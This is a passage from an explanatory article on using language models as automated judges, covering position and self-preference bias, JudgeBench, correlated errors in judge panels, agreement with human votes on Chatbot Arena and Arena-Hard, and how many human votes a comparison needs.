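In the 2023 mathematics test, GPT-4 judged answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. Some of the questions were easy, such as one asking for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 could calculate the correct total of $280 when asked separately. As a judge, it listed the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up as $295, the wrong total given in one of the answers.

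Asking GPT-4 to solve each problem before grading reduced the failures to 6 in 20. It still sometimes copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt, then supplying that solution as a reference, reduced the failures to 3 in 20.

A reference produced this way doesn't help if the judge can't solve the problem. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test this case. They gave GPT-4o difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 test items pairs a right response with a wrong one. Because one model wrote both, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

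The judge compares each pair of responses twice, once in each order. It gets credit if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as failures.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a more detailed one. A judge that guessed afresh each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so the 50% that Tan and colleagues gave for random guessing is too high. GPT-4o clearly did better than chance, but it still failed on almost half the pairs. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest.

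To see whether grading is easier than solving, the researchers also had four models answer the questions themselves.

| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all questions | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

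Overall, the models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. But all four were worse at judging code than at writing it, and better at judging mathematics than at doing it. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still grade answers to it badly, as the bookshop example also shows. Judges have particular trouble with the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o but only 44.8% on pairs it had written itself.

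The newest models score much higher on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues report 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.2% for GPT-5.4, with the built-in reasoning of Gemini and GPT-5.4 switched off. They scored a single judgment per pair and left out ties, so these figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. GPT-4o got 66.7% under the new scoring, about ten points more than under the old, but that difference is far too small to explain the gain since GPT-4o.

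These results don't solve the ability problem in general. JudgeBench contains errors that GPT-4o made in 2024, and the best judges are now capable enough to catch them. Judges must improve along with the models they grade, and the hardest answers to grade are always those at the limit of the judge's own ability.

A cheaper judge is good enough for some difficult tasks, though. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B gave the same pass or fail verdict as the human graders on 87.5% of 200 proofs, for a total of 32 cents. The leading models were not measurably better at this, but they were somewhat better at ranking proofs by quality, which matters if an evaluation needs finer distinctions than pass and fail.

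### Correcting one judge

The simplest remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. A cautious version declares a winner only if the judge picks the same answer both times and otherwise records a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and can discard a lot of information. In Awuni and colleagues' data, 55.4% of pairs got opposite winners in the two orders and so became ties.

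That figure is higher than indecision alone could produce. If a judge picks one answer with probability p regardless of order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The order of the answers must therefore have influenced the judges' verdicts. Swapping prevents this from favouring either model, but it doesn't show which answer the judge would have chosen without the bias. A tie caused by contradictory verdicts is also different from one in which the judge called the answers equal both times, and evaluations should count the two separately. Swapping doesn't reduce a judge's bias towards longer answers or its own answers, because those biases don't depend on order.

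Reference answers work well for questions with a definite answer, provided that the judge uses them. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short factual answers matched a reference. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on all three sets of questions, and on one set it did slightly worse than a program that only searched for the reference text. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was relying too much on its own knowledge. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with human graders on that set from 0.63 to 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

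A rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer, can help with open-ended questions by showing people what the judge is supposed to reward. The order of the answers can still affect the verdicts. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges compared answers on six rubric dimensions. Swapping the order produced errors in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% for the best judge. The medical study also used rubric scores and still found self-preference.

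AlpacaEval compares each model with one fixed baseline and reports how often the model wins. Its length-controlled version estimates how much the difference in length affects the judge's verdict, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, or log odds of 0.41, and its longer answers contribute 0.25 to that figure. Subtracting this leaves log odds of 0.16, or a win rate of about 54%.

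This is the same idea as Arena's style control and has the same weakness, because some of the extra length may have made the answers better. It also leaves other biases in place. Awuni and colleagues found an average family advantage of 6.7 points, which was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a length-controlled AlpacaEval top ten. The median gap was 1.09 points. Their judges were different from AlpacaEval's, so this does not show that the ranking is wrong, but a bias of that size could easily reorder it.

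Researchers can also train a model specifically to judge. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 Arena votes, which raised how often it gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped from about 16% to 65%. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge in three stages. The model first learned to apply rubrics, then to prefer good judgments over ones distorted by order, length or formatting. Finally, it was rewarded for giving consistent verdicts in single-answer and pairwise grading.

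On a test with human labels, the 8B version of FairJudge agreed with people 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from and 72.8% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. On another test, Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better than FairJudge. Leaving out the training stage meant to reduce bias lowered FairJudge's result on the first test by only about one point, though agreement doesn't directly measure bias.

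Trained judges can also fail badly on unfamiliar material. A model can learn which answers people tend to like without learning to find the error in a proof. Several older judges scored below 40% on JudgeBench, and PandaLM scored 13.1%.

### Panels and shared mistakes

Using several judges seems a natural remedy if a single judge is biased. Verga and colleagues at Cohere built a panel of three small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On difficult Arena prompts, the panel's ranking was closer to Arena's human ranking than GPT-4's was. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, whereas Arena's voters ranked it fourth. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

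A panel dilutes a bias that only one member has. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. When all four judges are weighted equally, this raises Qwen's average support by 1.9 points. The choice of members still matters, since a model with two judges from its own family on the panel has an advantage over a model with none. Replacing a panel that balanced the families with other panels changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

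Mistakes that the members share are harder to remove. Suppose that k judges make errors of equal variance σ² and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average error is:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Independent judges have r = 0, so the variance shrinks to σ²/k. If r is greater than 0, the panel is only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

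effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine judges from seven model families. The judges answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, each also labeled by 100 people, and the average correlation was 0.391. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would equal only about 2.6 effective judges.

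Kohli found similar results on three other tasks. The table also shows how accurate a majority vote would have been if the judges had made their errors independently.

| Task | Effective judges | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence relations (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
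| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems.

People disagreed about many of the questions, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But that can't be the main explanation, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same label. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

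Kohli's results are compatible with Verga and colleagues'. Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, which was a poor judge on some of their tasks. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, which an evaluator can identify only by checking the judges against known answers. A panel is a safer choice for someone who can't do this, but anyone with enough reliable labels may do better by picking the best judge.

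Using judges from different developers only partly reduces the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's data, errors were almost as strongly correlated across model families as within them, and the two most similar judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still outperformed every individual member. Adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

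Two or three well-chosen judges therefore provide most of the benefit of a large panel. The money for additional judges is better spent checking the verdicts against correct answers or human judgments, which can expose mistakes that all the judges share.

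## How closely automated judges match people

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This was their main evidence that a language model can stand in for human graders. The figure is accurate, but it covers only comparisons in which both judges picked a winner, which leaves out about a third of the data.

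### Ties and the 85% figure

The researchers measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a random question. When both judges picked a winner on MT-Bench's first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The 85% figure comes from 859 of 1,343 comparisons. In the other 484, at least one judge called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which the researchers counted as a tie. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and an expert and 63% between two experts.

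The table also includes the same test on Chatbot Arena votes. Random guessing would give 33% in the column for all verdicts, where there are three options, and 50% in the column for cases where both sides picked a winner.

| Judges compared | All verdicts | Both picked a winner | Share of verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two experts, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% | 66% |
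| GPT-4 and voters, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and voters, Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 and voters, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Excluding ties inflates the agreement scores of weak judges most. Claude-v1 often contradicted itself when the answers swapped places, and each contradiction counted as a tie. On the half of the votes that remained once ties were excluded, it agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4 did. With all verdicts included, its agreement rate was 11 points lower than GPT-4's.

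People also have trouble agreeing on ties. Judging from the figures, GPT-4 and the experts gave the same verdict in only about 32% of the 484 comparisons where at least one of them called a tie, and for two experts the share was about 27%.

A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgment. If nine in ten people prefer the same answer on every item, two people will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always picks the popular answer will agree with 90% of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore also measured how often individual experts agreed with the majority of experts, which is the most that any judge could achieve. On the first turn this was 90% without ties and 81% with them. These figures overstate that limit, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority and the comparisons averaged fewer than two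 votes each. Even so, GPT-4's 66% was probably some way below the limit.

### Unequal models are easy to judge

Agreement between GPT-4 and people also rose with the gap between the two models' win rates. They agreed on about 70% of decisive verdicts when the win rates were similar, and on nearly 100% when the gap was large.

Much of this rise requires no skill from the judge. A judge that ignores the answers and always picks the stronger model in a pair will agree with people on 95% of decisive votes if that model wins 95% of them, but on only 54% if it wins 54%. The 85% is therefore an average over a particular mix of pairs, drawn from six MT-Bench models that differed widely in quality.

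Today's leading models are much closer: Arena's leader has an expected result of only 53.7% against the tenth model. The 70% figure is a better guide than the 85% when choosing between two such models. Agreement of 70% is well above chance, so the judge is responding to something in the answers that people care about. But if the judge and the voters disagree on 30% of battles and the true margin is only a few points, those disagreements can decide the winner if they favor one model even slightly.

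The same problem affects comparisons between people. For LMSYS's 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, graduate students relabelled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and others between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They didn't know which model was which, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other on 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

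However, GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles whoever judged them. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% according to the voters and 89.4% according to one of the experts. If these win rates leave out ties, two judges who awarded wins at those rates without reading the answers would agree with probability:

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746

The voters and that expert agreed 72.8% of the time, which is no better than the baseline. The other three comparisons between voters and experts beat their baselines by about 5 to 12 points. So the votes contain information about individual answers, but less than an agreement of 73% to 83% suggests.

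Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict, given how often each gives each verdict, and 1 when they agree perfectly. It measures agreement on individual verdicts, but people usually use a judge to compare whole models.

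### Verdicts, rankings and scores

An automated judge can agree with people on individual verdicts, on the ranking of the models, or on the size of the gaps between models. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others.

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, and a noisy judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 15% of them. It will award A 85% of the battles that A should win and 15% of those it should lose:

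0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 57%

A still comes first. Random errors of this size shrink every lead by 30% but never reverse one, given enough battles.

Now suppose that people prefer A by only 52% to 48%, and a biased judge agrees with them except in 10% of battles, where they prefer A and it prefers B. B then wins by 58% to 42%, so the biased judge picks the wrong winner even though it agrees with people more often than the noisy judge does.

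| | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 85% | 90% |
| A's win rate according to people | 60% | 52% |
| A's win rate according to the judge | 57% | 42% |
| A's lead in Arena points according to people | 70 | 14 |
| A's lead in Arena points according to the judge | 49 | −56 |

The noisy judge gets the order right but understates A's lead by 21 points. A developer who only wants to know which model is better can ignore this error, but it matters to someone deciding whether A is worth twice the price.

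Researchers usually compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n)

The rank correlation can be very high even if the judge puts the leading models in reverse order. If a judge ranks 55 models correctly except for reversing the top ten, the squared rank differences add up to 330 and the correlation is still 0.988. Weak models are easy to tell from strong ones, and these easy comparisons dominate the result. The same reversal gives a correlation of 0.75 with only 20 models, and −1 among the top ten alone.

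### Arena-Hard

This weakness of rank correlation influenced the design of Arena-Hard, which LMSYS (2024) introduced in April 2024 as a cheap, automated substitute for Chatbot Arena's votes. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) calls the method for selecting Arena-Hard's prompts BenchBuilder.

The method groups 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena's visitors by meaning into more than 4,000 topics. Language models then give each prompt one point for each criterion it meets, out of seven, such as being specific, needing specialist knowledge or involving problem-solving. The researchers kept 250 topics whose prompts averaged at least 6 points and drew two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

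To score a model, GPT-4-Turbo compares its answers with those of a fixed opponent, an older version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one side to a clear win for the other, so a clear loss lowers the score more than a narrow one. It judges each pair in both orders, making 1,000 judgments per model at a total cost of about $25. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the judgments into a score.

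Arena reports 89.1% agreement between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena's ranking for English prompts, based on 20 leading models. This figure is an average score over the pairs of models that Chatbot Arena could separate with confidence. Arena-Hard scored 1 for a pair if it confidently gave the same order, −1 if it confidently gave the opposite order, and 0 if its confidence intervals overlapped. The figure is therefore neither a correlation nor the share of matching verdicts. A benchmark that confirmed 92% of the pairs, reversed 3% and left 5% undecided would score 89%.

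MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 91.3% with Chatbot Arena, but its agreement with Arena was only 22.6% when the comparison accounted for confidence intervals. The second figure is low because MT-Bench has only 80 questions, which left intervals too wide to separate most strong models, not because it put most pairs in the wrong order. The 91.3% came partly from score differences too small to be reliable.

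The researchers also used each benchmark to estimate the probability that one model would rank above another in Chatbot Arena. They scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A forecast of 95% for the wrong model scores 0.90, while a forecast of 55% for the wrong model scores only 0.30. Arena-Hard had a much lower average score than the other benchmarks. This is a good test for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, because it penalizes false confidence as well as wrong answers.

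The benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena is evidence about only one judge and one period. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Claude models generally scored higher, and several open models moved ahead of one version of GPT-4. Claude was more lenient about small errors in code and mathematics, even when it identified them. The two judges' verdicts were at most one step apart on the five-step scale in 80% of cases, but two judges picking steps at random would be that close in 52% of cases.

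The choice of judge still matters on newer versions of the benchmark. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point out that Gemini 2.5's win rate on the Arena-Hard leaderboard was 79.0% with one judge, which put it in 2nd place, and 49.1% with another, which put it in 8th. The published margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 points because they covered sampling variation but not the choice of judge.

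### Rebuilding human scores from a judge's verdicts

Kargi and Salinas tried to predict the scores that human votes would give. They used a public set of votes on 55 models and had eight open models each judge about 25,000 of the battles. Each judge rated both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality, completeness and clarity, and the researchers averaged the differences. Each judge rated every pair in both orders.

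They then treated each model in turn as if it were new. They estimated its score from a judge's verdicts on its battles with the other 54 models, and compared that estimate with its score from human votes. The table shows results for five of the eight judges. The errors are averages in Arena points, and "verdicts only" means that each battle counted only as a win, loss or tie.

| Judge | Kappa | Rank correlation | Error, verdicts only | Error, using the size of the judge's preference |
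|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.231 | 0.967 | 46.0 | 13.6 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.230 | 0.976 | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.182 | 0.943 | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.968 | 27.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.147 | 0.868 | 43.9 | 24.5 |

All eight judges agreed poorly with people on individual battles. Agreement was 44% to 49% with ties included, partly because people called about 40% of the battles ties. It rose to 72% to 78% when both the judge and the person picked a winner. The judges' rankings of the models were still close to the human ranking, but their scores were far off. Qwen3-32B had the smallest score error but one of the lowest kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance.

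Every judge tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low, which widened the gaps between them. This can happen when a judge is more consistent than people are. If voters prefer the stronger model's answers 60% of the time and the judge prefers them 70% of the time, the model's lead grows from 70 points to 147, even though the judge and the voters agree on which model is better.

Kargi and Salinas blame the practice of counting every win equally. A judge that rates two answers 9 and 8 has a much weaker preference than one that rates them 8 and 2, but the Bradley-Terry model receives a full win in both cases. Their remedy, soft Elo estimation, gives it a probability instead. If s is the difference between the two ratings, then:

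chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

The researchers chose β for each judge to fit the human votes on the other models. With β = 0.5, a typical value, ratings of 9 and 8 give the higher-rated answer a 62% chance of winning, and ratings of 8 and 2 give it a 95% chance. The size of the difference is informative. When a judge and a voter both picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time if the ratings were nearly equal and 85% of the time if the ratings differed by more than four points.

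This change cut the average error across all eight judges from 45.9 points to 17.9 and left the rankings almost unchanged. But most of the gain may come from treating every verdict less confidently rather than from identifying the doubtful ones. Counting every win as 75%, whatever the ratings were, gave an average error of 17.5 points. The researchers chose 75% after seeing which value worked best, which isn't possible with a new model. The error was 27.0 points at 65% and 19.5 at 85%.

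Combining all eight judges supports the view that overconfidence was the main problem. Taking the most common verdict in each battle improved the average rank correlation from 0.936 to 0.958, but increased the error from 47.6 to 56.0 points. A panel's combined verdict is more consistent than one judge's, so it can spread the ratings further apart. Averaging the eight judges' probabilities instead gave an error of 15.9 points.

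An average error of 18 points doesn't show how wrong the estimate for one particular model might be. Kargi and Salinas therefore added intervals by a method called conformal prediction. It uses models for which both the human score and the judge's estimate are available, and divides each model's error by the standard error of its estimate. With 27 such models, the researchers took the 26th smallest of these ratios as a multiplier, q. The interval for a new model is then:

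judge's estimate ± q × standard error of that estimate

If the new model is similar to the earlier ones, this interval has at least a 90% chance of containing its human score. Unlike an ordinary interval, it accounts for the judge's past mistakes as well as sampling luck.

With soft Elo estimation, the intervals were typically 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 using verdicts only. Even the narrowest is about ±37 points. The top ten models in Arena's November ranking spanned only 26 points, so a judge of this kind could place a new model near the top but not determine whether it was first or tenth. Arena's own 95% intervals for leading models in mid-November were ±4 to ±10 points.

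The condition that new models resemble old ones also matters. One test used only battles and models from before a cut-off date in May 2025 to place later models. The average error was 25.1 points, and the intervals covered 93% of the human scores. When the researchers reused the original multiplier on other data, the intervals covered only 71% of the human scores in a newer collection of votes and 82% in French votes. Recalculating the multiplier from human scores in the new data raised both figures to about 94%.

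On the French votes, the method also made two judges' rankings worse. The rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.808 to 0.577, although its error in points also fell. The gap between its two ratings was almost unrelated to how often people agreed with it, and swapping the answers reversed its choice in 46.8% of comparisons. Its estimates were bunched near the middle, which reduced the average error but made the order less clear.

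Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, ran a harder test, using only the 20 models with the most battles in a recent set of Arena votes. JudgeArena is free software for running several LLM-judge benchmarks with any judge. Verdicts from a judge based on Google's Gemma 4 31B replaced the human ones in 2,000 battles. The judge rated each answer from 0 to 10, and the software converted the difference into a probability in the same way, but with β fixed at 0.3. The scores differed from the human ones by 54 points on average, and the error was clearly larger when the researchers used only wins and losses.

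That is three times the error in Kargi and Salinas's study. The smaller number of battles and a β not fitted to the judge could both have contributed. The paper calls 54 points a faithful approximation, which is too generous for a ranking of strong models. With an error of that size, a developer could still see that a small model is hundreds of points behind the leaders, as several in the paper's case study were.

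On English prompts for the same 20 models, the general-purpose judges' rank correlations with people ranged from 0.67 to 0.78, well below most of those in the 55-model study. The main reason is probably that the models were closer in quality. The estimates are also very uncertain with so few models: Qwen3.5-27B's correlation of 0.67 had a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.87. A specialised judge, Skywork-Critic-70B, had the lowest correlation, 0.48. Price was a poor guide to quality. Gemma 4 31B tied for the highest kappa at $0.25 per thousand judgments, while a large Qwen model cost $4.16 and did slightly worse.

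Lushtaku and colleagues also checked how well judges matched people in each language with at least 100 battles. In three languages, agreement was not clearly better than chance, and JudgeArena leaves those languages out by default. A judge's good result in English therefore doesn't show that it is reliable in another language.

### Whose judgment should a judge match?

Kappas between 0.1 and 0.2 are low, but people scored little higher in one test. Lushtaku and colleagues relabelled 200 battles themselves and reached a kappa of about 0.2 with the original voters, while their best automated judges scored 0.17. The researchers say the judges outperformed them, but their own figures don't support this. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in taste or from voters who hardly read the answers, and no judge can predict it from the text.

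Disagreement among people limits how well a judge can match one person's verdict, but not how well it can match a score, because individual quirks largely cancel out over thousands of votes. A judge that predicted exactly what share of people preferred each answer would often disagree with a single voter, but with enough battles it could reproduce the human scores almost perfectly. Disagreement among people therefore doesn't fully explain the errors of 18 and 54 points.

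An automated judge also shouldn't match people's votes when those votes are wrong. LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In the same battles, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with each expert slightly more often than with the voters (76% to 81% of the time with the experts, and 76% with the voters in both sets of battles). The samples are too small to prove that GPT-4 was a better judge than the voters, but it was probably right in some of its disagreements with them.

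When an expert's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. The experts said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This suggests that many of the original votes were hasty or close calls. But the experts saw an opposing argument only when they disagreed with GPT-4, so the test could move their votes only towards GPT-4's verdict. A fairer test would also have shown them opposing arguments when they agreed with GPT-4.

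The rate of agreement also depends on whose verdicts GPT-4 is compared with. It agreed with the researchers who created MT-Bench on 92% of decisive first-turn verdicts, and with the recruited experts on 85%. The sample is only 201 verdicts, but the researchers may well have had clearer ideas about what a good answer should contain, because they wrote the questions.

Agreement with the voters, mistakes included, is the right target for a company that wants to predict its position on Arena, but a poor one for a company that needs correct answers. In Jung and colleagues' mathematics battles with exactly one correct answer, a judge that always picked the correct answer would agree with the voters only 74% of the time. A judge trained to reach 85% would have to learn some of the voters' mistakes.

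## How many human judgments a comparison needs

With enough human votes, researchers could find out which model people prefer without an automated judge. The number of votes needed depends mostly on the preference margin, which is how far the true share of decisive votes for one model is from one half. This number rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in a share p of decisive votes, so the margin is δ = p − ½. In a sample of n votes, the observed share typically misses p by about 0.5/√n if the models are close. This is its standard error. An evaluator who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate declares a winner only if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half, because two equal models would produce such a result by luck in 5% of samples. To catch a real difference in 90% of samples (90% power), the true share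 must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold. The margin therefore has to equal 3.24 standard errors:

δ = 3.24 × 0.5 / √n

Solving for n gives the rule that Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends to evaluators:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% adds about 42%.

The table works through Lee's example, then two score gaps from Arena's ranking without ties, where the scores describe only decisive votes.

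| Difference to detect | Win rate | Margin | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% win rate | 56.0% | 0.060 | about 730 |
| 15 Arena points | 52.2% | 0.0216 | about 5,600 |
| 2 Arena points | 50.3% | 0.00288 | about 317,000 |

Since about a quarter of the leading models' battles end in ties, 5,600 decisive votes would take roughly 7,500 battles.

An evaluator who stops early and finds no significant difference has not shown that the models are equal. With 500 votes, the test would fail to detect a true 56% win rate about a quarter of the time. Lee rightly recommends reporting such a result as underpowered.

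Lee's other suggestion, to estimate the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and put it into the rule, is less useful. If a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, its true win rate could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. About 66 votes would be enough if the true rate were 70%, but no number of votes would be enough if it were 50%. It is safer to decide in advance what margin would matter in practice and collect enough votes to detect it.

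### Learning from other pairs

The 427 models in Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026 form 90,951 possible pairs, so even nine million votes would average only about 100 per pair. A direct comparison with 100 votes can reliably detect only a win rate of 66% or more, which is too coarse to separate the models near the top.

But Arena also uses indirect comparisons, because it fits all the scores together. A vote between A and C gives less information about A and B than a direct vote would, but it helps to compare A with every other model. Suppose 20 closely matched models each meet equally often. Detecting a 15-point gap between any two of them from direct votes alone would take about 5,600 votes for each of the 190 pairs, or about 1.07 million in total. A single Bradley-Terry fit needs only a tenth as many, about 107,000. With K such models, the fit estimates each difference as precisely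 as if the pair had K/2 times as many direct votes.

This reduction in votes depends on how well the Bradley-Terry model fits the data, and it is too small to separate models that are nearly tied. The average model in the November ranking had about 43,000 votes. Two models with that many votes each must be roughly 8 points apart for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a 2-point gap, each would need about 634,000 votes.

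### Lee's evidence from real votes

Lee estimated margins for 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each, and for the 15 pairs in MT-Bench's human data. Lee then repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from the real votes and counted how often a standard test found a difference.

The median margin across all 34 Arena pairs was 0.321, a win rate of 82%, which 26 votes are enough to detect. Six of the pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, meaning that the better model won at most 60% of decisive votes. Their median margin was 0.072, which requires about 506 votes. These figures don't support the impression Lee's abstract gives that most comparisons have margins too small for the usual number of votes.

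Near ties are much more common among today's leading models. A margin of 0.10 corresponds to 70 Arena points. The top ten models in the November ranking were within 26 points of each other, so all 45 pairs among them are near ties by Lee's definition.

Lee also classified as near ties 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons of generated images and 41% of 66 pairs of models on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code before judging it. These figures are less reliable because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. A model with a true win rate of 70% against another would win between four and six of ten battles about a third of the time, and the two would then look nearly tied.

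The rule also assumes that votes are independent. Lee calculated that if all the votes on a pair had a correlation of just 0.001, no number of them would give 90% power to detect a 55% win rate, because errors that votes share do not average out. Lee found no problem with correlation among votes on the same prompt, since over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair. But votes can also be correlated because one person votes many times, or because a news story brings in thousands of similar visitors in a week.

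### Do curated questions enlarge the margins?

Lee advises evaluators who can't afford enough votes to consider curated questions like MT-Bench's, on the grounds that these produce larger margins. Lee's own table of margins shows the opposite:

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 0.187 |
| Median | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Margins of 0.10 or less | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | 3 of 15 (20.0%) |

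MT-Bench's margins are smaller at all three points, and a slightly larger share of its pairs are near ties. But there are too few pairs for this to be good evidence that curated questions shrink margins. The 95% interval for the median is 0.216 to 0.371 for Arena and 0.181 to 0.403 for MT-Bench.

Another of Lee's tables supports the claim. In samples of 50 votes, the median lead was 6.56 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.87 on Arena. However, 6.56 standard errors from 50 votes implies a margin of about 0.34, not the median of 0.285 above. The Arena figure also comes from almost ten times as many samples as the MT-Bench one, so it probably covers far more than 34 pairs. The gap between the two leads may simply reflect different sets of models.

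Lee's best argument is that, for pairs of models in both datasets, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee concludes that curation removes noise, but the number of votes per prompt also affects this variation. Nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote, so its win rate could only be 0% or 100%. MT-Bench questions had several votes each, and averaging them reduces the variation even if the choice of questions makes no difference. Curated questions may well enlarge margins, but showing this would require having the same voters compare the same models on both kinds of question.

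### Spending votes more cleverly

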